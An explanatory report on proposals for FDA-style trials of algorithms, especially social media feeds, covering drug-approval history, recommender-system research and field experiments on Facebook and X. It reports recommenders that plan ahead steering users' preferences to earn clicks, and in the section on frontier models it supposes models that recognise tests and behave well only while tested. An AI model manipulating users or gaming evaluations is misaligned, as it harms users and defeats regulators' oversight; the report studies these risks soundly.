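# The 2019 proposal by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell for FDA-style trials of AI algorithms

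## The 2019 proposal and the drug-approval model it borrows

In August 2019 WIRED published an op-ed by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell arguing that powerful algorithms should go through something like the trials required for new medicines. In the United States a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the results of tests on people and approved it. A social media company faced no such requirement when it changed the software that decides what its users read, and Groth, Nitzberg and Russell wanted to introduce one. The idea is usually called "an FDA for algorithms", and other writers, before and since, have proposed it for quite different kinds of software.

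An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. The op-ed dealt with feed algorithms that use reinforcement learning. Feed algorithms, which engineers also call recommender systems, choose the posts a user sees and put them in order. In reinforcement learning, the system's makers choose a reward, such as a click, and the system learns by trial and error how to collect more of it.

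Nitzberg was executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre based at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Groth had recently written *Solomon's Code*, a book about humanity in a world with thinking machines. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, was CHAI's faculty director and the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard university textbook on AI. CHAI's announcement of the op-ed on 15 August 2019 named only Nitzberg and Groth as authors.

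### The argument

CHAI's notice, *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), summarizes the op-ed's reasoning, and the premises below follow that summary rather than the op-ed itself.

1. Feed algorithms that learn by reinforcement, together with bots (automated accounts) that amplify targeted messages, have increased political radicalism.
2. The algorithms can have this effect because they are able to modify people's preferences.
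3. Before a company deploys a product with that power to billions of people, somebody should find out what it does to society.
4. An organisation like the FDA should therefore organise digital clinical trials, meaning controlled tests of what an algorithm does to people, ahead of wide release.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A system rewarded for clicks can raise its score by finding posts the user already wants, or by gradually turning the user into someone who clicks more. The second route is a preference shift, meaning a change that the system causes in what its user wants or believes. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system gets the same reward for a click either way.

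Russell (2020) made the same charge a year later in *Progress Report 2020*, written with CHAI's staff. He writes that content-selection systems choose what half the world's population sees every day, and that their pursuit of a fixed objective such as "engagement" has moved people toward extremes. The passage cites no supporting study, so in 2020 the first premise remained a plausible claim in need of an experiment.

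The case for trials can still hold without proof that feeds radicalise people. Not knowing whether they do is a reason to test them, and drug regulators require trials without waiting for proof of harm. The step from the third premise to the fourth is harder to justify, because companies or academics could run the trials and publish the results without an agency's approval.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the resulting data to allow or refuse the firm's next step. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator prefers. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the experiments and hardly any from the agency's decision.

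CHAI's notice covers only the testing half of the drug-approval model. It does not cover who could block a release, what finding would justify blocking one, or how the new body would be set up, and neither do the other sources used here. The arrangement it describes also differs slightly from drug approval, because the FDA-like body organises the trials, whereas drug companies run their own and the FDA reviews them.

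Russell was still working on the missing design four years later. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI that he wrote with Andrew Critch, repeats the view that society will eventually need to regulate algorithms as it regulates food and drugs, and discusses how to begin classifying and testing them. It tentatively proposes a standard descriptive language, similar to the diagrams software engineers use to specify a program, and a new technical discipline to go with it, which is still far from a plan for a working agency.

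The second premise is also difficult because people's preferences change all the time, often for the better, and often because of something they read. Russell and his staff listed the "plasticity of human preferences" among CHAI's open problems. The first version of their theory of safe AI assumed stable preferences, and they warned that machines built on that assumption might freely modify what people want. A trial could detect a preference shift, but the regulator would still have to argue about whether the shift was an injury, a question that does not arise with a liver toxin.

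### How a drug gets approved

The FDA's chart *Drug Approval Process* lays out the sequence that Groth, Nitzberg and Russell wanted to borrow. The company that wants to sell the drug, which the agency calls the sponsor, first tests it for toxicity on several species of animal. The company then files an Investigational New Drug application for permission to test the drug on people. The application describes the early results, the drug's composition and manufacture, and the plan for the human trials. FDA reviewers check that the plan does not expose anyone to unreasonable risk and that participants will give informed consent.

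Three phases of trials follow, each larger than the last. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and is mainly about safety. Researchers identify the most frequent side effects and often study how the body breaks down and excretes the drug. Phase 2 involves hundreds of patients with the disease, and researchers look for early signs that the drug works. In controlled trials, they compare patients taking the drug with similar patients taking a placebo or a different drug. Before Phase 3, the sponsor and the agency discuss how to design the large studies. Phase 3 involves thousands of patients and tests the drug in different populations, at different doses and alongside other medicines.

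If the results look good, the sponsor submits a New Drug Application with all the animal and human data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to review it. Its physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then review the evidence, other staff check the label and inspect the factory, and the agency either approves the drug or sends a letter of response. For serious diseases with no good treatment, the agency can move faster by accepting a "surrogate endpoint", such as a blood test result, in place of a benefit that patients would feel.

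Trials cannot reveal every effect of a drug, so post-market monitoring follows approval. The sponsor must keep sending safety updates, and doctors and patients can report harm through a voluntary system. New risks usually lead to a stronger warning on the label, sometimes to limits on use, and in rare cases to withdrawal.

The FDA acquired these powers in stages, after people had died. A 1906 law set minimum standards of purity and labelling but did not require anyone to show that a medicine was safe. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of advanced AI, the company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company shipped 633 crates. The liquid contained diethylene glycol,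 a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the stock, but more than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse.

Thalidomide exposed gaps in the 1938 law. In 1960, an American manufacturer that had run no controlled clinical trials applied to sell the sedative, which was already on sale abroad. The FDA held up the application for a year because even cursory animal tests did not match the company's claims, during which time doctors learned that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children around the world were born with disabilities. There were 17 such births in the United States, according to *Certified Safe*, even though the FDA had never approved the drug. The law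 let doctors try a new medicine on any number of patients if they called it an experiment, and the company had handed out tens of thousands of doses this way.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 tightened the rules for experiments on people, gave the FDA 180 days to review a new drug application, and required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe. Marks (2022) notes in *Automating FDA Regulation* that the modern system of phased trials became the norm as a result.

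This history is an awkward precedent for feeds. The sulfanilamide deaths came within weeks, doctors could connect them to a particular bottle, and a laboratory could find the poison in it. A rise in political radicalism has many possible causes, so nobody is likely to trace it to a feed afterwards. That weakens the hope that a scandal will force a law through, but it strengthens the case for trials with a control group. The thalidomide loophole is more directly relevant. Software companies test changes on some of their users all the time, and a rule that exempted whatever a company chose to call an experiment would exempt many of those changes.

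### Two other proposals for an FDA for algorithms

Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) had already made the fullest legal case for such an agency. Tutt was then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, writing in a personal capacity. He had in mind machine-learning systems whose failure could kill people, such as those that drive cars, assist in surgery, diagnose illness or run the power grid.

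Tutt would leave most software alone. He sketches a scale of algorithms that starts at Type 0, a fixed set of instructions. Type 1 algorithms vary in ways people can easily predict and explain, while Type 2 algorithms are "black boxes" whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Types 3 and 4 are for machines that match human intelligence and machines that improve themselves. Only the most opaque, complex and dangerous types would face scrutiny, and only certain algorithms in certain uses would need approval before sale. He does not set the cutoff at a particular type. The agency could also approve a system with conditions, such as limiting a driving algorithm to highways, and punish anyone who marketed it for other uses.

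Tutt's sample standard for a self-driving car is fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, shown with 95% statistical confidence. Even a fleet with no fatal accidents would need to drive about 265 million miles to meet this standard. For a system that screens job applicants, the standard is that its favoured pool does not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%, shown with the same confidence. Tutt took the driving figure from 2012 American road data, but there is no official figure for an acceptable rate of radicalisation per hundred million posts.

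Tutt argues against leaving the damage to the courts because tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) and criminal law both depend on finding fault, which is hard to establish when an algorithm causes harm. Lawyers know roughly what it means for a person to be negligent, but have no comparable idea of a negligent algorithm. Causes are hard to trace as well. If a hiring system turns away too many women, the reason might be a programmer's typo, skewed training data, prejudice in the wider society that the data reflect, or chance. Responsibility may be split among several firms if one writes the code, another sells the data, and a third adapts both for a use that neither foresaw. Lawsuits also come only after the harm is done, which matters most when errors are rare and grave. Tutt prefers one federal agency to fifty state regimes because algorithms move easily across state lines, and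 differing state safety standards would be more likely to stifle innovation than to promote it. He also opposes dividing the work among the existing federal agencies for cars, aircraft and so on, since two of them might regulate the same algorithm differently depending on whether it was in a car or a drone.

Tutt's case rests partly on the claim that machine learning works in an "almost entirely alien" way. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) objects that this is only partly right, because some algorithms are much more predictable than others. The objection is fair, but it barely weakens the proposal, since Tutt's scale sorts algorithms by predictability.

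Tutt mentions the Facebook and Twitter feeds only as everyday examples of machine learning, and he puts systems that predict which films people will want to watch among those that are "not necessarily dangerous if they fail". In their op-ed, Groth, Nitzberg and Russell worried about a feed that succeeds in getting clicks but causes harm by the way it gets them. An agency that looked only for malfunctions would pass such a feed.

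In the Harvard Business Review in 2021, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued for randomised controlled trials of a third kind of software, algorithms that help decide who gets a loan, a job, an apartment or a prison sentence. As an example of what goes wrong without such trials, she cited a system at Michigan's unemployment agency that falsely accused 34,000 people of fraud. She suggested that an agency similar to the FDA could make sure algorithms are tested enough before anyone uses them on the public.

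Véliz worries mainly about self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose many employers use an algorithm that rates an applicant as a poor prospect. If the applicant then finds no work, the rating looks accurate even though it caused the outcome. An audit of past accuracy would miss this. Véliz therefore proposes splitting applicants at random into two groups. The algorithm scores everyone, but its scores decide the outcome only in the first group, while human assessors decide in the second. If people with low scores do well in the second group, the algorithm is probably faulty.

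This is a good design, but the trial produces a career record only for people who were hired. Human assessors who share the algorithm's biases will reject many of the same applicants, and nobody will learn how those applicants would have done. Employers could fix that by hiring some applicants at random, though that is a lot to ask. The second group also needs to be protected from the algorithm at other firms, because if they all use it, a low score will hurt an applicant's chances everywhere.

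Véliz also hopes that trials would show whether an algorithm relies on causes or on mere correlations, for example on a candidate's education or on the fact that most past employees were men. This seems too much to expect of trials. Deciding at random who is subject to an algorithm shows how its use affects people and can expose a biased result, but it does not reveal which features inside the system produced that result. This limit hardly matters for the op-ed's purpose, since Groth, Nitzberg and Russell wanted to measure the effect on people.

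Trials of this general kind exist, mostly in medicine. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) cites a survey of 41 of them, in which 93% of the completed assessments measured only clinical or policy outcomes and did not analyse the model's errors. A hospital can use such a trial to decide whether to keep a tool, but engineers learn little from it about what to repair. According to the same paper, the FDA has had trouble adapting its trial requirements to software that changes so quickly.

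## How a trial could show what a feed algorithm does to people

### Why a feed might change its users

Russell said on a podcast, summarized in Wright's *Rise of the machines* (2022), that he suspects hundreds of small nudges a day shift users' preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) frames this as a reinforcement learning problem. The "state" is the user and their history on the platform, an "action" is the item the system recommends, the reward is the user's feedback, and a rule determines how each action changes the state. A system that learns to reach high-reward states is therefore learning to steer the user.

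Whether a recommender changes users' behaviour in order to get more clicks depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of gardening posts and 20% of angry political posts, and each political post makes the user 5 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. A short-sighted, or myopic, recommender compares 30% with 20% and always shows gardening, for an expected 3 clicks over ten posts. A recommender that plans ten posts ahead shows politics despite fewer expected clicks at first, because the expected total is 4.25. By the tenth post, the user is clicking 65% of the time.

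Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give other reasons why a platform might benefit from changing its users' preferences. It may have more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with weak ones. Users who choose predictably are also easier to serve. Recommenders have traditionally optimized for immediate results, but by 2022 YouTube, Meta and others were working on recommenders that used reinforcement learning, which can optimize for longer-term results.

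A myopic recommender can still change people by accident, and it can also misjudge what interests them. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports a study that found X's feed favours posts that clash with users' stated values. The researchers suspect that users reply to such posts to argue with them. If so, the system is counting annoyance as interest, and a trial that measured only engagement would make the same mistake.

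### Simulating a feed before release

Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, propose a way to check, before real people use a feed algorithm, whether it would shift their preferences. This check would serve the same role as animal tests in drug testing.

Carroll and colleagues start from platforms' existing records of which posts each user saw and which one the user picked. They train a neural network on these records to estimate a user's preferences at each moment. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so to infer them from clicks, the researchers assume that people tend to pick the items they value most, with some randomness. Training adjusts the network's estimates until, under that assumption, they predict users' actual choices.

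The trained network can then stand in for the users of a new recommender. The recommender offers some posts, the network generates a plausible choice, and the researchers add that choice to the user's history. Repeating this many times gives a forecast of how preferences across the population would shift. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the network handles sequences of posts that no past recommender produced, so the old records need to come from a varied set of recommenders.

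Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" in preferences that they somewhat trust, rather than defining which shifts are bad. The crudest is no change at all. A better one is how preferences would change if the user saw randomly chosen posts, which approximates having no recommender. The further a new recommender moves people's preferences from these safe shifts, the more investigation it needs.

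That distance compares the user's preferences at each step, u, with the preferences the same user would have had on the safe path, s. The model treats preferences and posts as lists of numbers, and the value to the user of the post they picked, x, is the dot product u·x. The distance is the expected value of (u·x − s·x), added up over all the steps. It is large when people enjoy posts that they would not have enjoyed if the recommender had left them alone.

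Finally, the designers can train a recommender to avoid unsafe shifts in users' preferences. They reward it equally for how well its posts satisfy the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with a random feed.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. The users started near 130 degrees. In some other areas of the circle, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The table gives the average totals over 1,000 runs, with the recommenders trained and scored using the simulated users' true preferences.

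| Recommender | Engagement | Value to initial preferences | Value to random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with posts that their original selves would have found worthless. The myopic recommender pushed people in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalty fixed most of this, although the high sums in the last row are unsurprising, since that recommender was trained to maximise the sum. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would probably consider substantial.

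A regulator would have to rely on the learned network, because real users' true preferences are unknown. The network did less well here. For an unpenalised recommender that planned ahead and had trained in simulation, it estimated a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It still ranked that recommender below the penalised one. On this evidence, a company might be able to use the method to find which of two feeds is safer, but the method could badly understate how harmful the worse one is.

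The bigger problem is that the researchers found manipulation in a simulation whose design rewarded it. They acknowledge this, and also that real people change their minds because of beliefs about the world, which their simulated users lack. The experiment shows that the test can detect manipulation where it exists, but provides no evidence that it exists on Facebook or YouTube.

Later modelling has made simulated users more lifelike. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) puts them in a social network and lets them react to recommendations instead of passively absorbing them, but they are still equations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the trade-off between simulations and field studies. Simulations can run for long periods and test feeds that do not exist, but their assumptions may not hold outside the model. Field studies observe real behaviour, but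 usually for a short time and within the platform's limits.

### Switching a feed off, and switching it on

Meta and a team of outside academics ran several large trials during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts, more untrustworthy posts and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. The chronological feed did not measurably change their political knowledge, their views on issues or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

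In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feed but ranked all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower. Among 23,377 users, posts from like-minded sources made up 36% of posts in the treated group and 54% in the control group. Eight measures of political attitudes showed no detectable change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes a trial that removed political ads for some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, which also had no detectable political effect.

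Taken at face value, these results count against the op-ed's first premise, that feeds have made people more radical. Some critics blamed Meta's involvement. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. A more useful criticism concerns what the trials compared, because according to Iyer, people with chronological feeds spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube, which have their own feed algorithms.

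Stars and Stripes (2023) reported another objection from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents in 2021. She argued that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed too. If the algorithm had already affected users by then, turning it off would not undo those effects.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this idea. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm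 on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Users switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though three times as many people took part in that comparison. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarization.

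Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain the asymmetry. Users who were new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Users who left the algorithm kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what it had led them to read. If they are right, a trial that only took existing users off the algorithm for a few months would show little about its effects.

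This would reconcile the X result with Meta's, although the two conflict less than headlines might suggest. Both teams found no political effect from turning an algorithm off, and neither found any change in affective polarization. The Meta trials did not test turning one on. The platforms also differ greatly in how much political content people see. Political posts made up about half of what Gauthier and colleagues' participants saw on X, but only 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020.

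The lasting-effects explanation is uncertain. The users who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may respond differently to an algorithm than other people do. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. Participants reported most of the data on whether they stuck to their assigned feed. Nyhan and colleagues' treatment pushed down posts from like-minded accounts that users already followed, so followed accounts do less to explain their result, and any lasting effect in that trial would have to be psychological.

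### Changing what the feed promotes

Other researchers have left the algorithm on and altered its output. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in Science, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to a language model, which flagged any political post containing at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. After three days of normal use, the extension altered feeds for seven days, moving flagged posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

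People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the group that saw fewer). The researchers found no significant change in engagement. They had screened out people whose feeds contained hardly any politics, so the average effect across all X users would presumably be smaller.

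CHAI researchers led a longer trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election, and randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternatives. One alternative inserted posts from reputable news sources, and another promoted posts that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

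The five alternatives together lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees on the 100-degree scale, which Stray and colleagues equate to two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own side. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not improve, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds.

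The evidence for this result is weak. The *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024) listed ten primary outcomes, and a trial with ten independent outcomes has a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result even if nothing works. Chance is still not the most likely explanation, because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

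### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large trials. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula is:

people per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The effect, d, is in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.03, the trial needs 15.68 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group.

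Surveying people at the start of a trial greatly reduces the number needed, since most of the differences between them at the end were there at the beginning. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, the early survey accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variation in the last answers. Researchers then need only 36% as many people, or about 6,300 per group.

Nyhan and colleagues had roughly 11,700 participants per group and report that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019. The formula gives the same figure if the correlation was about 0.85. An effect of 0.03 would almost certainly have shown up, so a shortage of participants does not explain their null result.

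The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge hoped that as many as 12,000 people would stay to the end, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, the results that reach significance tend to be overestimates. Gauthier and colleagues turned the algorithm on for about 600 people and compared them with about 600 others. Those groups were too small to rule out a change of 0.03 in affective polarization, so the null result on that measure does not contradict Stray and colleagues.

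A big platform could easily find 35,000 accounts. The difficulty is getting people to answer questions about politics again several months later.

### Starting with new users

All these trials recruited people who already used the platforms. A company could instead assign each new user to a ranked or a chronological feed on the day they join, and follow both groups for a year. Researchers would then see which accounts people follow, which groups they join and which tastes they develop under each feed. A switch-off test begins after most of this has happened. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments or experiments on new users, though they found no sign that their treatment affected newer Facebook users differently.

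After six months, researchers could move half of each group to the other feed. This would test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in the same population, with people's starting feeds assigned at random. At 6,300 people per group, the four groups would need about 25,000 people. The second phase would need care because, as *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains, the effects of a temporary change can outlast it when the recommender learns from people's responses.

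A trial with new users could also directly test the mechanism described in the op-ed. The field trials above compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, or changed which posts and ads people saw. None compared a short-sighted recommender with one that plans ahead, so even a large effect would not have shown whether the system was steering people to get more clicks later. A platform could make that comparison by randomly assigning new users to the two versions of the same algorithm, but outsiders with a browser extension could not, because they don't control how the platform trains its system.

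One drawback of this design is that people who join Facebook today are unlikely to resemble those who joined fifteen years ago, and most have spent years on other feeds. It also raises an ethical concern, because the feed could harm participants. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, partly to avoid making anyone more extreme, and they had a rule for stopping early if participants' welfare changed much more than expected. A trial of new users would need such a rule too, but the ethical objection is weaker because the company would otherwise give everybody the ranked feed.

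Even a perfect trial of this kind would miss effects that spread from one user to another. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which posts spread and write accordingly, which changes the supply of posts for everyone. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts that were written to rank well in the algorithmic one. If the algorithm makes both groups angrier, comparing them will not reveal the shared increase. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design has the same limitation, and expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more than their trial did. Assigning whole countries to different feeds would capture some of these effects, but there are few countries to assign and posts cross borders.

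These trials would also miss rare harms, because they measured averages, and radicalism is largely about a small number of people at the extremes. If a feed pushed one user in 10,000 into a violent movement, a trial with 6,300 people on that feed would more likely than not contain no such case. Among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, the same rate would mean about 23,000 cases.

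## When a regulator's approval works, and where AI strains it

### Why tests and a veto reinforce each other

Suppose a company has developed a product with a 10% chance of being harmful. The product would bring society a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,500 if it is harmful. These invented numbers illustrate what each half of approval regulation contributes. Releasing the product untested has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60. A regulator with a veto but no test results should therefore block it, so nobody gains or loses.

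With a test that catches 80% of harmful products and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the regulator can allow only products that pass. Society then gains 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 from the safe products and loses 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,500 = 30 from the harmful ones that pass, so the policy is worth 51 before the cost of testing. If the test caught only 46% of harmful products, the gains and losses would cancel out. Below that, it would be better never to release the product, even if it passed.

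A test may achieve nothing if the regulator can't block products that fail it. Suppose the company collects the whole benefit but would pay only 5% of any loss, or 75. Releasing the products that fail would earn it 0.09 × 100 = 9 from the safe ones and cost it 0.08 × 75 = 6 from the harmful ones. The company does better by ignoring the test and releasing everything, which returns the net result for society to −60.

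Carpenter and Ezell describe two more ways in which the powers support each other. Regulators need particular results to make a decision, so they have a reason to specify how companies run their tests and to check that companies follow those instructions. Drug companies also make more money from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the agency that will judge its next application. A social media company that revises its feed often would have a similar incentive.

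Fines are a weaker threat. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reports in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that rich technology firms often treat them as a budget item.

### What drugs have and software may lack

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that help approval regulation work for drugs, and compare them with the situation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The list is also useful for feed algorithms.

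A regulator needs an identifiable product to approve. A drug's molecule is the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A feed algorithm keeps changing and shows each user something different. If every revision needed a months-long trial, the approved version would be out of date before anyone could use it. The regulator would need a rule about which changes create a new product, perhaps any change to what the system is rewarded for.

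Frontier models are just as hard to treat as fixed products, because customers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on data of their choice) or by connecting it to other software. A model can also be dangerous before release, because a thief who copies it can use it, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf. A check at the point of sale may therefore come too late.

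Social media feeds are better suited to approval in that the firms behind them are easy to identify. A few well-known companies run the feeds that reach billions of people. Drug companies are easy to identify too, since they have to claim patents and pay for expensive trials. The developers of frontier models are mostly well known, but many other organisations adapt and deploy those models, often without the information they would need to test them properly. The AI Now Institute points out that if the law covered every company that develops AI for its own use, Walmart would count as an AI company.

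The available tests also have to measure the risk. Drug researchers know to look for liver damage, have established ways to measure it, and run trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. For social media feeds, surveys can detect small changes in affective polarization, but nobody has decided how large a change would justify a veto.

The problem is worse for frontier models, because some of the harms people fear have never happened, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to bank stress tests, which also depend on somebody anticipating the right scenario. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

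Unlike a pill, a model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. In the example above, suppose that harmful models recognised the test half the time and always passed when they did. Detection would fall from 80% to 40%, and the approval policy would be worth −9. With a feed, the company could simply run a tamer version during the trial, even if the feed itself could not recognise the test.

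Approval works better when the regulator can see whether testing has taken place. Drug trials are hard to hide because they need the FDA's permission and involve hospitals and outside scientists. Even so, drug companies often fail to complete the studies they promise to do after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a 2013 check on drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments.

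Outsiders rarely learn about the experiments that platforms run on their users. AI developers keep inconsistent and incomplete records of their own tests, and they face far less scrutiny than banks do. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Development also needs to be visible. Selling a new medicine in secret is difficult, partly because insurers will pay only for recognised treatments. A change to a social media feed is much easier to hide, because users who start seeing angrier posts cannot tell whether the algorithm or the news has changed. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice and report it, but such reports would not reveal smaller modifications or training in uncooperative countries.

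Finally, the structure of the drug industry makes the FDA's job easier. It has few enough companies for the agency to keep track of, and doctors and insurers can refuse to prescribe or pay for a drug they think should not have been approved. A social media feed reaches its users without any such professional check. The cost of training may limit frontier AI development to a few firms, though cheaper methods and openly released models make it easier for others to enter.

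On this evidence, feeds are difficult mainly because they keep changing out of public view, and frontier models mainly because their danger is hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell stress that none of this is an "impossibility result". Regulation itself helped create several of the conditions that make drug approval work. Laws defined what counts as a new drug, and drug companies set up departments to deal with regulators.

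Europe used to have weaker drug standards than the United States but moved towards the American ones, so strict regulation in one country does not always lead others to compete by being lax. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could start with lighter rules for AI and learn from them, but acknowledge that this is a poor plan if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

### Would liability work better?

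Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, use a mathematical model to compare approval with liability, under which developers pay for harms they cause, such as political polarization. In the model, a developer chooses how novel to make an algorithm. More novelty makes the algorithm more useful but its effect on society more uncertain. The developer can first release it to a small group, which reveals exactly how harmful it is.

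In a hypothetical society of 99 households and one developer, an algorithm has a total benefit of 100. The developer charges enough to capture the entire benefit but suffers only its own share of the harm. Without regulation, the developer would keep selling the algorithm unless it did more than 100 of harm to each person. The right limit for society is 1 per person, because a harm of 1 to each of 100 people cancels out the whole benefit.

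A regulator could refuse to approve anything above that limit, but the developer would still choose too much novelty. An algorithm that did 0.9 of harm to each person would be approved. Society would gain only 10 from it, while the developer would gain 99.1 and have little reason to design something safer. Approval corrects the decision to release an algorithm but not the earlier decision about what to build. This result assumes that more novel algorithms carry more expected harm even after the regulator has screened out the worst ones.

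If the developer must pay for the harm to everyone, and can afford to, it makes both decisions correctly without a regulator's approval. If the law caps payments at the developer's revenue, the worst outcomes cost the developer too little, so it again chooses the wrong level of novelty and may skip a small-scale release that society would want. Guerreiro and colleagues find that if the regulator combines limited liability with a compulsory small-scale release, the outcome is the best possible whenever testing is worthwhile for society. In other cases, it is close to the best if the test is short compared with the product's life.

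This supports the op-ed's call for trials, but suggests that an agency with a veto may be unnecessary. However, the model's assumptions are hard to meet, because real trials of feeds have needed thousands of people and still left a lot of uncertainty, and a court would have to put a price on each degree of polarization. Another obstacle in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The AI Now Institute reported in 2024 that this protection seemed to extend to the algorithms that platforms use. If it does, approval might be more practical for feeds, even though it is second best in the model.

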